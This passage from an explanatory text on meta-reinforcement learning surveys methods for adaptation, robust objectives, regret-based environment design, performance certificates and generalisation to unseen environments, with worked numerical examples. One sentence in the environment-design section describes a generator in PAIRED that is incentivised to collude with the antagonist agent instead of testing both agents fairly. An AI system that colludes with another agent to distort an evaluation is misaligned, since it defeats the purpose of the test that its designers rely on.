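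A policy for small MDPs may not need its full history. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) proposes replacing the history with a table that has one row for each state-action pair. Each row records how often the agent has tried that action in that state, the average reward, and how often each next state followed. With ten states and five actions, the table has 50 rows of 12 numbers, however long the trial lasts. It doesn't keep the order of events, and neither does an exact belief. The method requires that the agent see the full state and that the number of states be small, so it wouldn't work directly for AdA's camera images.

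### Language models

A language model usually receives the whole transcript as input, so even a model trained in the ordinary way has memory. Experiments that apply meta-reinforcement learning to language models therefore compare training objectives. Ordinary training rewards each attempt by itself, while meta-reinforcement learning also rewards an early attempt for what the model learns from it.

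*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) introduces LaMer, a method that treats each puzzle or task as an MDP. The agent attempts it over several episodes and writes reflections on the feedback, while its weights stay fixed. LaMer outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on Webshop (a simulated online shop).

In Minesweeper the mines are hidden, so an early attempt can provide information about the board. Sokoban normally shows the whole board. If nothing is hidden, a failed attempt can still show that a plan doesn't work, but a perfect planner would have known that in advance. The gain on Sokoban would then come from making better use of limited computation.

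A fair comparison also has to allow for luck. An agent that has a 50% chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt, and learns nothing between attempts, will on average solve 75% of the puzzles at least once in two attempts. Evidence of adaptation therefore requires a higher success rate on the second attempt alone than on the first, measured on puzzles chosen without regard to the first result.

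The tasks in LaMer's main comparison resemble those it trained on. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) sets a harder test. It uses a method called ORBIT to train a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests the model on different games, such as Mastermind and mazes. Each game instance is an MDP with a hidden part, such as a secret code or the layout of a maze. A strategy for Minesweeper doesn't help in Mastermind, so the model has to transfer a general habit of testing possibilities and using the results.

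Two other methods apply the framework to mathematical reasoning. They treat each maths problem as an MDP in which the model doesn't know which approach leads to the right answer. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) introduces BARL, which trains a language model to maximise its expected return under a belief over several possible MDPs, and to switch strategies when the current one seems to be failing. The paper reports better results than ordinary reinforcement learning on synthetic and mathematical tasks, with fewer tokens (the word fragments a model writes).

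*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a related method raised average accuracy over five maths benchmarks by 1.4 percentage points for one base model and 2.2 for another. The paper puts these gains at two to three times those from GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with rewards for the final answer only, so the advantage over GRPO is roughly one percentage point. The base models had already been trained with reinforcement learning or had learned from models that had, which left less room for improvement.

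The idea of a hidden environment applies only loosely to these maths experiments. A robot learns about friction from how the floor affects its movement, but a model working through a proof gets no new information from outside, so its only evidence is its own further reasoning. In the running example without feedback, an ideal agent gains nothing from exploring because its belief can't change, but a language model can gain because it hasn't yet worked out everything that follows from the question.

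### One behaviour that works everywhere

Training across many environments could also produce a single robust behaviour that doesn't adapt. A robot that always takes short, wide steps may stay upright on both ice and gravel without telling them apart. In the running example, this is the policy that always plays Safe.

Either explanation could account for a high score in new environments. Distinguishing them requires changing what the policy remembers or observing how its behaviour changes with experience.

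| Measurement | One behaviour everywhere | Adaptation | What else could look like adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the task in one environment | Same score each time | Score improves | A better starting position, or difficult runs ending early |
| Erase the memory partway through | No change | Score drops, then recovers | Losing track of velocities or of an unfinished movement |
| Redraw the environment and keep the memory | Same average score | Score drops, then may recover | Difficult environments coming back into the sample |
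| Compare actions in the same state after different histories | Same actions | Different actions | Histories that also reveal other hidden parts of the state |
| Train the same policy without memory | Same score | Lower score | A memoryless policy that trained badly |

In the running example, erasing an adaptive policy's memory returns its average reward to 0.5 for one step, while the policy that always plays Safe continues to earn 0.6.

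Most trained policies probably combine the two, so the size of the effect matters as well as its existence. One way to measure it is the share of the memoryless policy's shortfall that memory recovers, where the shortfall is the distance to the oracle return. In the ten-step running example, this is

$$\frac{9.5-6}{10-6}=0.875 .$$

Peng and colleagues had no oracle for their arm, but an oracle could not succeed more than 100% of the time. Measured against that limit, memory recovered at least two thirds of the memoryless network's shortfall on the real arm and nearly half in simulation. The real-arm estimate rests on only 40 attempts, and both estimates depend on how well the memoryless network was trained, because a poor one exaggerates the benefit of memory. LocoFormer was not compared with a memoryless transformer trained with equal care on the same 100,000 robots. That transformer's score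 on the ten test robots would show how well a single way of moving can work on all of them.

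## Average, worst-case and regret objectives

Meta-reinforcement learning usually maximises the average return over the task distribution, but a policy with a high average return can still fail in rare environments. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues point out in *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) that if 10% of a product's users report poor performance, other people may not buy it, even if it works very well on average.

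In a skewed version of the running example, environment A has probability 0.95 and B has 0.05. A trial is one episode of ten steps, and a wrong guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. Always playing Left earns 10 in A and 0 in B, for an average of 9.5. Safe earns 6 in both. As in the earlier version where a wrong guess ended the trial, the agent has no chance to adapt after guessing wrong, so the designer has to decide whether 3.5 extra points on average are worth earning nothing in one trial out of twenty.

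### Four objectives

As before, $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $i$, $w_i$ is that environment's probability, and $V_i^*$ is its oracle return. A designer could choose the policy with

- the highest mean return, $\sum_i w_iJ_i(\pi)$;
- the highest worst-case return, $\min_i J_i(\pi)$;
- the highest conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of environments;
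- the lowest maximum regret, $\max_i\,[V_i^*-J_i(\pi)]$, an objective known as minimax regret.

For a finite family, the CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\min_{v}\sum_i v_iJ_i(\pi)\qquad\text{with }0\le v_i\le \frac{w_i}{\alpha},\quad \sum_i v_i=1 .$$

An adversary may multiply any environment's weight by up to $1/\alpha$, as long as the weights still add up to one. With $\alpha=1$ the objective is the mean over environments, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the worst case. $J_i$ is already an average over runs, so one unlucky run in an easy environment doesn't make that environment a bad one.

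When $\alpha$ is at least 0.05, the worst fraction $\alpha$ for Left contains all of B and some of A, so Left's CVaR is $10-0.5/\alpha$.

| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Mean | Worst case | CVaR, $\alpha=0.05$ | CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Safe | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Left and Safe tie at $\alpha=0.125$ because the adversary can then multiply B's weight by eight, from 0.05 to 0.4, and the two policies have the same ordinary average when B's weight is 0.4. Choosing a robust objective is therefore much like training on a harsher task distribution, and the algorithms below differ mainly in how they find that distribution.

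Worst-case return stops being useful if there is an environment where every policy fails. If we add an environment C, a kitchen with no power where every action gives 0, then every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and the objective can't distinguish Left from Safe. CVaR has the same problem if $\alpha$ is no larger than C's probability. Regret still distinguishes them because the oracle return in C is also 0, so no policy has any regret there. The largest regret is still 10 for Left and 4 for Safe.

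Maximising the worst-case return and minimising the largest regret can also favour different actions when some environments offer less reward. Suppose the agent must commit to one action for all ten steps, and every reward in B is a tenth of its usual size. Left earns 10 in A and 0 in B, Safe earns 6 and 0.6, and Right earns 0 and 1. Safe has the best worst case, but its largest regret is 4, in A, whereas Left's is 1, in B. Maximising the worst case means choosing Safe over Left, which gives up 4 points in A to gain 0.6 in B, however unlikely B is.

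Regret also has a weakness, because the oracle knows which environment it is in and the policy doesn't. Suppose some members of the family start in front of Chen and colleagues' ten doors, only one of which leads to reward. Over 100 steps, any policy has a regret of at least 90 in one of these members. A policy that picks a door at random has a regret of exactly 90 in each of them, so its largest regret is 90 whether it plays Left or Safe in A and B. Averaging the regret doesn't help, because that is equivalent to optimizing the mean objective.

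### Why worst-case policies tend to be over-cautious

"Robust" can describe a policy that withstands errors in the model of one environment, or a policy that does well across many different environments. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) associates the first aim with robust reinforcement learning and the second with robust meta-reinforcement learning. Methods designed for the first aim can be much too pessimistic for the second.

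One way to combine several environments into a single uncertain MDP is to merge their transition probabilities into ranges. The merged model is rectangular, meaning the probabilities can vary independently in each state, so a drone may plan for a wind that pushes it towards every obstacle it passes, although no real wind does that.

A policy can also be too cautious because it ignores evidence. *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that assumes every human driver is aggressive, whatever the driver has just done. It waits until the road is clear and blocks the traffic behind it.

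The best worst-case policy can still explore. In the ten-step running example where mistakes are recoverable, trying Left and switching if it fails guarantees 9, while Safe guarantees 6. In the skewed example, the best worst-case policy plays Safe because a wrong guess can't be corrected, not simply because the objective takes the minimum over environments.

### Training on harder environments

The obvious way to train for CVaR is to run the policy in a batch of environments and learn only from the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them. Engineers do the same with the worst fraction of runs in a single MDP, where this method can fail badly.

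Policy gradient methods make an action more likely if the return that followed it was above a reference level, called the baseline, and less likely if it was below. If every return is positive and the baseline is zero, learning only from the worst runs makes the actions in those runs more likely, which is the opposite of what the designer wants. To avoid this, the baseline has to be the $\alpha$-quantile of the returns, the level that separates the worst runs from the others. This rules out the learned baselines that most modern algorithms use to reduce noise.

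Greenberg and colleagues prove that this bias disappears when the selection is over environments. Let $P_\theta(x)$ be the probability density of return $x$ under a policy with weights $\theta$, and let $b$ be the baseline. In a single MDP with quantile $q$, the baseline contributes

$$\int_{-\infty}^{q}b\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(x)\,dx ,$$

which is generally not zero, because changing the policy changes how often returns fall below $q$. In meta-reinforcement learning, each selected environment $i$ keeps all its runs, good and bad, so the integral covers every possible return:

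$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}b\,\nabla_\theta P_{i,\theta}(x)\,dx=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0 .$$

The policy can affect its returns in an environment but not the probability of drawing that environment. Environments move in and out of the worst fraction as the policy improves, but those at the boundary have the same value, so swapping them doesn't immediately change the CVaR. The proof assumes that returns and values vary continuously, which isn't true for a family of two environments.

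The simple method, which Greenberg and colleagues call CVaR-ML, is now unbiased but wasteful. With $\alpha=0.05$ it discards 95 environments out of every 100. Their main algorithm, RoML, looks for hard environments instead of waiting for them to turn up:

1. Draw a batch of environments from an adjustable distribution $D_\phi$, which starts out equal to the real task distribution.
2. Run the current policy in each and train on the whole batch with any standard meta-learning algorithm.
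3. Estimate the $\alpha$-quantile of returns under the real distribution, correcting for the fact that the batch contains too many hard environments.
4. Select the environments with returns below that quantile, or the worst 20% of the batch if that is more.
5. Refit $D_\phi$ to the selected environments, with the same correction, and return to step 1.

In principle this makes training up to $1/\alpha$ times as data-efficient. It requires control over the training environments and a known task distribution. If $D_\phi$ can have only one peak, RoML can't concentrate on very heavy and very light robots at once.

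Greenberg and colleagues first tried RoML on a navigation problem with a slippery bridge over an abyss. VariBAD learned to take the short way across, with occasional falls, while RoML on top of VariBAD learned to take a longer, safer route. They then ran twelve simulated locomotion problems, with $\alpha=0.05$, 30 training runs for each method and 1,000 test environments. These are the CVaR returns for the half-cheetah, where higher is better:

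| Method | Unknown target speed | Unknown mass | Unknown mass, head size and damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| VariBAD | −202 | 1072 | 835 |
| RoML with VariBAD | −184 | 1259 | 935 |
| PEARL | −1156 | 1115 | 800 |
| RoML with PEARL | −1089 | 1186 | 808 |
| CVaR-ML | −897 | 38 | 76 |
| PAIRED | −725 | 438 | 218 |

RoML had a higher CVaR than its base algorithm in all 18 comparisons. The gain was 17% for VariBAD with unknown mass but only one point, from 1140 to 1141, for PEARL on a problem with ten unknown parameters. The mean return also rose slightly in five of the comparisons, perhaps because hard environments are useful for training. CVaR-ML, whose gradient is unbiased but comes from too few environments, failed to learn any of the half-cheetah problems, even with much more training.

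### Several levels of robustness

RoML assumes that the designer knows the task distribution and has chosen $\alpha$. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, consider a distribution that shifts by an unknown amount between training and deployment. If the shift were known to be at most $\varepsilon$, one could solve

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{q:\,D(w\Vert q)\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_i q_i\big[V_i^*-J_i(\pi)\big],$$

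where $D(w\Vert q)$ measures how far a new distribution $q$ is from the training distribution $w$. This is the largest average regret over nearby distributions, which is milder than the largest regret in any one environment.

Ajay and colleagues analyse a search problem that shows how a robust policy differs from one trained for the best average. The agent ends each episode in one place and searches at random until it finds the goal. If it visits the right place with probability $d$ per episode, the search takes $1/d$ episodes on average. The average over training tasks is lowest when $d$ for each place is proportional to the square root of the probability that the goal is there. If ten familiar places hold the goal in 99% of training tasks and ten unfamiliar places hold it in the other 1%, the policy with the best training average needs about 11 episodes to find a familiar goal and 110 to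 find an unfamiliar one. A policy that searches everywhere equally needs 20 for either.

On the training tasks, the specialised policy needs an average of 12 episodes, compared with 20 for the robust policy. If half the goals in deployment are in unfamiliar places, the specialised policy needs 60 and the robust policy still needs 20. If no training goal was in an unfamiliar place, the specialised policy never looks there. The robust policy explores more widely, and Ajay and colleagues contrast this with ordinary robust reinforcement learning, which produces more conservative policies. But searching carries no danger in their example. In the skewed example, where a wrong guess is fatal, greater robustness still means playing Safe.

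Preparing for too large a shift also has a price, so their method, DiAMetR, trains several policies and chooses among them later:

1. Train an ordinary RL² policy, which corresponds to $\varepsilon=0$.
2. For each of several larger values of $\varepsilon$, train another policy while an adversary shifts weight towards the tasks it adapts to badly, within the limit $\varepsilon$.
3. In deployment, treat the policies as slot machines. Use Thompson sampling to pick one, run it for a whole trial, record its return and repeat.

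The adversary can reweight the training tasks or use a learned model to generate new ones. In four simulated navigation and manipulation problems, DiAMetR matched or beat the meta-learning methods RL², VariBAD and HyperX, and its lead grew with the size of the shift. DiAMetR had 250 trials to choose a policy. The comparison was fair in that the other methods could use as many trials for further training, but each result comes from only four training runs.

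The 250 trials limit where DiAMetR is useful, because it uses them to learn about a new distribution of environments, while the policy it selects learns about the current environment. A company that installs robot chefs in hundreds of homes in a new country could use the method, but a family with one robot has only one kitchen, so that robot would need to decide how careful to be within a single trial.

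### Caution about what remains unknown

Within a trial, an agent can limit its caution to what it hasn't yet learned. In an example from *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022), a robot arm has to insert a peg into one of two boxes. The near box takes only small pegs, and the far box takes any size. After a few movements, the robot can work out how strongly its motors respond, but it can't determine the peg's size without trying to insert it. It should adjust to its motors and use the far box if it is still unsure of the peg's size.

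Their method, SIRSA, keeps an uncertainty set, a range of plausible values for each unknown parameter:

1. Start with a given range.
2. After each step, have several neural networks estimate the parameters from recent experience. Their mean and spread define the new range.
3. Give the policy the current state and this range.
4. To train the policy, sample parameter values from the range, estimate the return under each, and improve the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$.

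The networks learn from the true parameters of the training environments, which SIRSA needs to know. In deployment it receives only the initial range.

Xie and colleagues compared SIRSA with methods that use only one of its two components. System identification estimates the parameters but maximises average return. EPOpt trains a cautious policy for the full range of environments, and Set-EPOpt does so for whatever initial range it is given, but neither narrows the range during a trial. The worst case is the lowest return among 50 environments sampled from a test range, and the figures are averages over ten training runs.

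| Method | Half-cheetah, worst | Half-cheetah, mean | Peg, worst | Peg, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System identification | 3774 | 4393 | 73.7 | 101.3 |
| EPOpt | 2272 | 2717 | 43.2 | 75.1 |
| Set-EPOpt | 3806 | 4477 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| SIRSA | 4146 | 4872 | 83.4 | 109.5 |
| Told the parameters | 4246 | 4851 | 78.2 | 122.0 |

Of the methods that weren't given the parameters, SIRSA had the best worst case and the highest mean, so acting cautiously didn't lower its average here. On a third problem, a small four-legged robot, the methods scored about the same, probably because one way of walking suited every version of the robot.

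Excessive caution from preparing for too wide a range can't fully explain EPOpt's poor scores. When Xie and colleagues tested half-cheetah policies on the full range, which is what EPOpt trained for, it still scored 1516, compared with 3360 for Set-EPOpt. EPOpt may simply have trained badly.

SIRSA doesn't explore deliberately, and Xie and colleagues leave deliberate exploration for future work. In the original running example, a sufficiently cautious agent that is unsure whether it is in A or B would play Safe for the whole trial, as QMDP does, and never find out. Combining identification with caution works best when the agent can learn what it needs from ordinary actions, as the robot arm learns about its motors.

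Xu and colleagues address another difficulty, that the belief itself may be wrong. Their policy maximises return under the worst belief within a distance $\xi$ of the inferred one. Suppose the agent's belief in A is 0.9 and it has one step left. With $\xi=0.2$, the worst belief in A is 0.7, so Left is worth at least 0.7 and still beats Safe. With $\xi=0.4$, the worst belief is 0.5, and Safe is better. Protecting against every possible belief would mean choosing Safe regardless of the evidence.

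Another option is to sort environments into groups and let the adversary change only the belief about the group. Suppose a policy earns 10 and 2 in the two members of one group and 8 and 4 in the two members of another, and all four are equally likely. Both groups average 6, so shifting belief between them has no effect. An adversary that can change each member's probability by 0.2 would move weight from the 10 to the 2 and from the 8 to the 4, which lowers the average to 3.6. In the full worst case, all the weight is on the lowest-earning environment and the policy earns 2.

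Xu and colleagues prove that the group version always has a value at least as high as the other two. This isn't evidence of a better policy, because the group version protects against less and relies on the designer's probabilities within each group being correct.

The half-cheetah problem has 18 environments in six groups, one for each joint that might fail. Training on individual environments was unstable even at $\xi=0.05$, but training on groups was stable up to $\xi=0.2$. Within that range, raising $\xi$ made the policy more robust to errors in its belief. At 0.25 and above, group training was also unstable.

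### Designing environments by regret

RoML searches for environments where the return is low, so it can waste effort on environments that nobody could do well in. Searching for high regret avoids this, but needs an estimate of the best possible return. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, obtains one by training a second agent. *PACE* (2026) calls it the first principled approach to unsupervised environment design, in which a program creates the training environments, or levels, for an agent. One round works as follows:

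1. A generator proposes a level.
2. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each play it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. In practice, according to *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), PAIRED uses the antagonist's best run and the protagonist's average.
4. Training pushes the generator and the antagonist to increase this difference and the protagonist to reduce it.

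The difference is zero when a level is impossible, because both agents fail, and close to zero when it is very easy, because both succeed. The generator therefore gains most from levels that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't yet, and the levels get harder as the protagonist improves.

In theory, this is a game between the generator and the protagonist. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the guarantee that, under certain conditions on the rewards, the protagonist can solve every solvable level if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. The conditions have to exclude levels like the ten doors. An agent that knows the right door can solve each of these levels, but no single policy can be relied on to solve them all, so a generator that maximizes regret could keep producing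 them forever.

Training may also never reach an equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that the minimax theorem, which would justify treating the game this way, doesn't hold for neural networks. It proposes a modified objective for which training provably converges to a first-order Nash equilibrium, a weaker condition which roughly means that neither side can gain by a small change.

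Another problem is that the estimated regret can be lower than the true regret. If the best possible return on a level is 10 and both agents earn 2, the estimated regret is 0 but the true regret is 8, so the generator has no incentive to keep the level. The generator also shares the antagonist's reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the resulting collusion, in which the generator has an incentive to help the antagonist succeed instead of testing both agents fairly.

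Most later methods drop the antagonist. Prioritized Level Replay stores earlier levels and replays those with the highest scores for learning potential. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes ACCEL as also making small edits to stored levels to keep them at the edge of the agent's ability. The 2025 work on novelty combines regret with a measure of how much a level differs from earlier ones, which should help when many high-regret levels are nearly the same.

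Greenberg and colleagues made the only direct comparison of PAIRED with robust meta-learning, and PAIRED did much worse than plain VariBAD, which has no robust training. However, PAIRED was scored by CVaR, which isn't its objective, and was run with settings from the original PAIRED work. The result is a reason to doubt that PAIRED transfers easily to these control problems, but it isn't a fair test of regret as an objective.

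### Certificates from sampled environments

None of these algorithms comes with a guarantee for environments that the designer hasn't sampled. Schnitzer and colleagues provide one by testing the finished policy on fresh environments. They assume that each environment's parameters come from a fixed but unknown distribution, and that the designer can run the policy in sampled environments without knowing their transition probabilities:

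1. Sample a set of environments and split it into a training set and a verification set.
2. Learn a policy from the training set by any method.
3. In each verification environment, use recorded runs to calculate a range for every transition probability. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the true values all lie within the ranges.
4. Find the policy's lowest possible performance within those ranges, which gives a lower bound for that environment.
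5. Take the smallest of these bounds, $\tilde J$, as the guaranteed performance.

The certificate then limits the risk, which is the probability that the policy's performance in a newly drawn environment is below $\tilde J$:

$$\Pr\Big\{\,\Pr_i\big[J_i(\pi)<\tilde J\,\big]\le\varepsilon\Big\}\ge 1-\eta .$$

The inner probability is over the next environment, and the outer one is over the sample used for verification. With $\eta=0.01$, the procedure gives a valid risk bound at least 99% of the time.

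The calculation is simple if the designer can measure each $J_i$ exactly. The risk can exceed $\varepsilon$ only if none of the $N$ sampled environments falls in the worst $\varepsilon$ of the distribution, which has probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Setting this to 0.01 with $N=300$ gives $\varepsilon\approx0.015$. The main theoretical contribution of Schnitzer and colleagues is to allow for lower bounds that may be wrong. With 300 verification environments and $\gamma=10^{-4}$, their risk bound is 0.027.

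For a simulated drone that must reach a target without hitting obstacles, the certificate has $\tilde J=0.710$. With 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of new weather conditions would lower the drone's chance of success below 71%. Its true success rate in the worst sampled conditions was 71.1%, just above the certified value. On all six benchmarks, the guaranteed performance was within about 1% of the true worst case in the sample, and the measured risk was between 0.2% and 0.5%, far below the bound. These results used up to a million simulated runs in each environment, which would be infeasible with a real drone.

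The designer can discard the worst few environments to get a higher $\tilde J$ at a higher risk. Discarding five of the 300 raises the risk bound to 5.2%, and discarding ten raises it to 7.5%. In the skewed example, the designer could certify Safe for a return of 6 without discarding any environments. A sample of 300 would include about 15 copies of B, so to certify Left for a return of 10, the designer would have to discard all of them and accept a risk bound above 5%.

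A sample of 300 environments still has about a 74% chance of missing one that occurs with probability 0.001. Even if it did, the certificate would be valid, because its risk bound allows for failures that rare. Reducing the bound to 0.001 would take about 4,600 environments, even with exact measurements. The certificate also applies only to the distribution the designer sampled from.

The theorems cover policies with memory, but the experiments used memoryless ones. An adaptive policy makes step 4 harder because the standard calculation then allows the transition probabilities to change during the run, which makes the bound too pessimistic. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest estimating performance directly from repeated runs instead. For an adaptive policy, each run would have to be a whole trial starting with an empty memory, so that the estimate includes the performance lost while the policy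 is still learning.

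## Environments that training did not include

A robot chef trains in 200 simulated kitchens and then starts work in a new one. If the new kitchen comes from the same task distribution, the only difficulty is that the robot trained on a finite sample. If it comes from a different distribution, such as one where people cook on wood stoves, even unlimited kitchens from the training distribution might not have prepared the robot for it.

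### New environments from the same distribution

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the standard way to do well on new examples is to do as well as possible on a large training set from the same source. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that this approach can produce the wrong policy in reinforcement learning. In its example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that clearly marks the otters.

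In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so following the map is the best policy in each of them. But it will misread some new maps. If it reads 80% of them correctly, following the map succeeds 80% of the time, whereas peeking would succeed 95% of the time. The map contains the answer, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense, but the robot is uncertain how to read it. A supervised classifier with the same uncertainty has to give an answer and can do no better than the most likely one, but the robot can peek instead.

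Ghosh and colleagues also ran an experiment as close to supervised learning as possible. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name which of ten types it is. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture. The episode ends when the agent guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses. They trained DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones.

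The trained policy is deterministic and memoryless, so it either names the right type at once or repeats the same wrong answer until time runs out. Two modified agents did better on new pictures. One guesses at random after a first mistake, and the other tries the labels from most to least likely. All three agents did equally well on the training pictures, so the training score could not be used to identify the better ones.

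Suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. The DQN policy then averages 2 wrong guesses per picture, because it makes 20 on each of the other 10%. Random guessing after a mistake lowers the average to about 0.9. Elimination lowers it to 0.5, even if the agent can't tell which of the other nine labels is more likely.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues model this kind of ignorance as hidden state. Let $\mathcal D$ be everything the agent observed in training. Many MDPs are consistent with $\mathcal D$ but differ in situations the agent has not met. In the clothing experiment, each of these MDPs is a complete rule for labelling pictures, and all the rules label the training pictures correctly. Bayes' rule turns a prior over MDPs into a posterior $P(M\mid\mathcal D)$, the probability of each MDP given $\mathcal D$.

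The epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge) draws one MDP from this posterior at the start of each episode and doesn't tell the agent which. It has the form of a latent MDP whose task distribution is the posterior. Proposition 5.1 states that if the true MDP was drawn from the prior, the expected return of any policy at test time equals its return in the epistemic POMDP:

$$J_{\mathrm{po}}(\pi)=\mathbb E\big[J_M(\pi)\mid\mathcal D\big].$$

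The proof takes one step, because the posterior is by definition the distribution of the true MDP given the evidence. It follows that the policy with the best expected return in new environments is the Bayes-optimal policy for this POMDP. In general, that policy needs memory, even if every environment is fully observed. For the clothing pictures, the Bayes-optimal policy is a process of elimination.

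The proposition specifies which problem to solve, but that problem can rarely be solved as stated. Nobody knows the correct prior over all the kitchens or game levels a policy might encounter, and the posterior is hard to compute even given a prior.

Without memory, the best policy for the pictures chooses labels at random, each with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability, as in Ajay and colleagues' search problem. Suppose two labels are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. This policy picks the likelier one two thirds of the time and averages 0.8 wrong guesses. Always picking the likelier label averages 4, given the limit of 20, while an agent with memory averages 0.2. Randomising therefore recovers most of the loss from having no memory.

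### Hedging against what training left open

A policy can be optimal in nearly every MDP that fits the evidence and still be a bad choice. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' constructions, an action called "switch" gives a reward of 1 in one MDP and a large penalty in the other, while "stay" always gives 0. Suppose the penalty is 199 and the MDP with the penalty has a probability of 1%. Always switching is optimal with 99% probability, but its expected reward is −1 per step. Choosing between the two actions at random with equal probability gives −0.5, and always staying gives 0.

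The best policy may even avoid every action that is optimal in some MDP. Ghosh and colleagues prove this for memoryless policies with an example much like the running one, where the best choice corresponds to Safe. A method that only combines the optimal policies for the separate MDPs could not find that choice. The rewards in their example reveal which MDP the agent is in, however, so over a long enough episode an agent with memory would do better by trying a risky action once.

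A policy should hedge by acting randomly only where it is uncertain, but many training methods reward randomness in general. Suppose an agent makes ten left-or-right choices in a row and returns to the start if it hasn't reached the goal, which is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. The best memoryless policy randomises only the first choice and then keeps going in the same direction, so it needs two attempts on average. It would need about five if it also went the wrong way 10% of the time at each later choice, and 1,024 if it chose at random throughout.

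More training environments and explicit uncertainty therefore help in different ways. Training in more zoos makes the robot better at reading maps, and once it reads more than 95% of new maps correctly, it should use them. Until then, peeking is better, and the robot needs some representation of its uncertainty to choose it.

A policy with memory can still fail to adapt to a new environment. Suppose the running example has twenty training rooms, each painted a different shade. A recurrent network can learn which shades go with A and which with B, and earn 10 over ten steps in every training room without using past rewards to choose its actions. In a room with an unfamiliar shade, it has to guess. If it guesses right 70% of the time and never switches, it averages 7. If it switched after a reward of 0, it would average 9.7. Both policies earn 10 in every training room, so chance or the network's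 design determines which one it learns.

Training rewards the second policy only if the network is sometimes wrong during training. One way to arrange this is to hide the shade. Another is to use more environments than the network can memorise, as DeepMind did with AdA's billions of tasks.

### LEEP, an ensemble that hedges

Ghosh and colleagues' own method, LEEP, approximates the posterior with a small number of resampled training sets:

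1. From the training environments, draw several new sets of the same size with replacement, so that each set repeats some environments and omits others.
2. Train one policy on each set.
3. Penalise each policy for differing from the combined policy.
4. In deployment, use the combined policy. It takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action and rescales these so that they add up to one.

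With 200 training levels, each policy's set contains about 127 different ones. The policies then disagree where the choice of action depends on which levels they trained on, and this disagreement serves as a proxy for the agent's uncertainty. Suppose three of four policies give Left a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives Right 0.9. Averaging them gives Left 0.7, but LEEP's rule keeps any action to which at least one policy gives a high probability, so Left and Right each get 0.5.

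The tests used Procgen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates. The policies trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full distribution. Over five training runs per game, LEEP had higher test returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of an untrained, random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action can walk into the same wall until time runs out, whereas a random policy eventually wanders out of a dead end.

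The ensemble and the penalty both contributed to LEEP's performance, since an ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP. Averaging the policies did worse than taking the highest probability that any of them gave each action. Distral, a multi-task method with a similar structure, learned the training levels faster but didn't do better on new ones.

These 2021 results are evidence that hedging helps in four games, which Ghosh and colleagues picked because earlier work had found large gaps between training and test scores in them. The results are weaker evidence for the theory. With four policies, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the theorem behind LEEP requires a penalty weight of at least about 3,500, but LEEP uses a weight of 1 and a different form of the penalty. LEEP's policies are also memoryless, so they can hedge by acting randomly but can't eliminate an answer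 that has just failed. The experiments therefore don't show how much more a policy with memory would gain.

### Bounds for a different distribution

When the new environment comes from a different distribution, the training evidence says less about it, and any guarantee has to depend on how different the distributions are. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the drop in return between the training environments and the target ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). Let $P$ be the training distribution over MDPs, $Q$ the target distribution and $n$ the number of training MDPs. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected drop is at most

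$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2D(P\Vert Q)}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\theta;M_{1:n})}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i I(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)}{n}}\right).$$

- $D(P\Vert Q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are the same and can be infinite when they aren't. More training environments don't reduce it.
- $I(\theta;M_{1:n})$ is how much the meta-learned parameters reveal about the particular MDPs they were trained on. Divided by $n$, it should shrink as $n$ grows.
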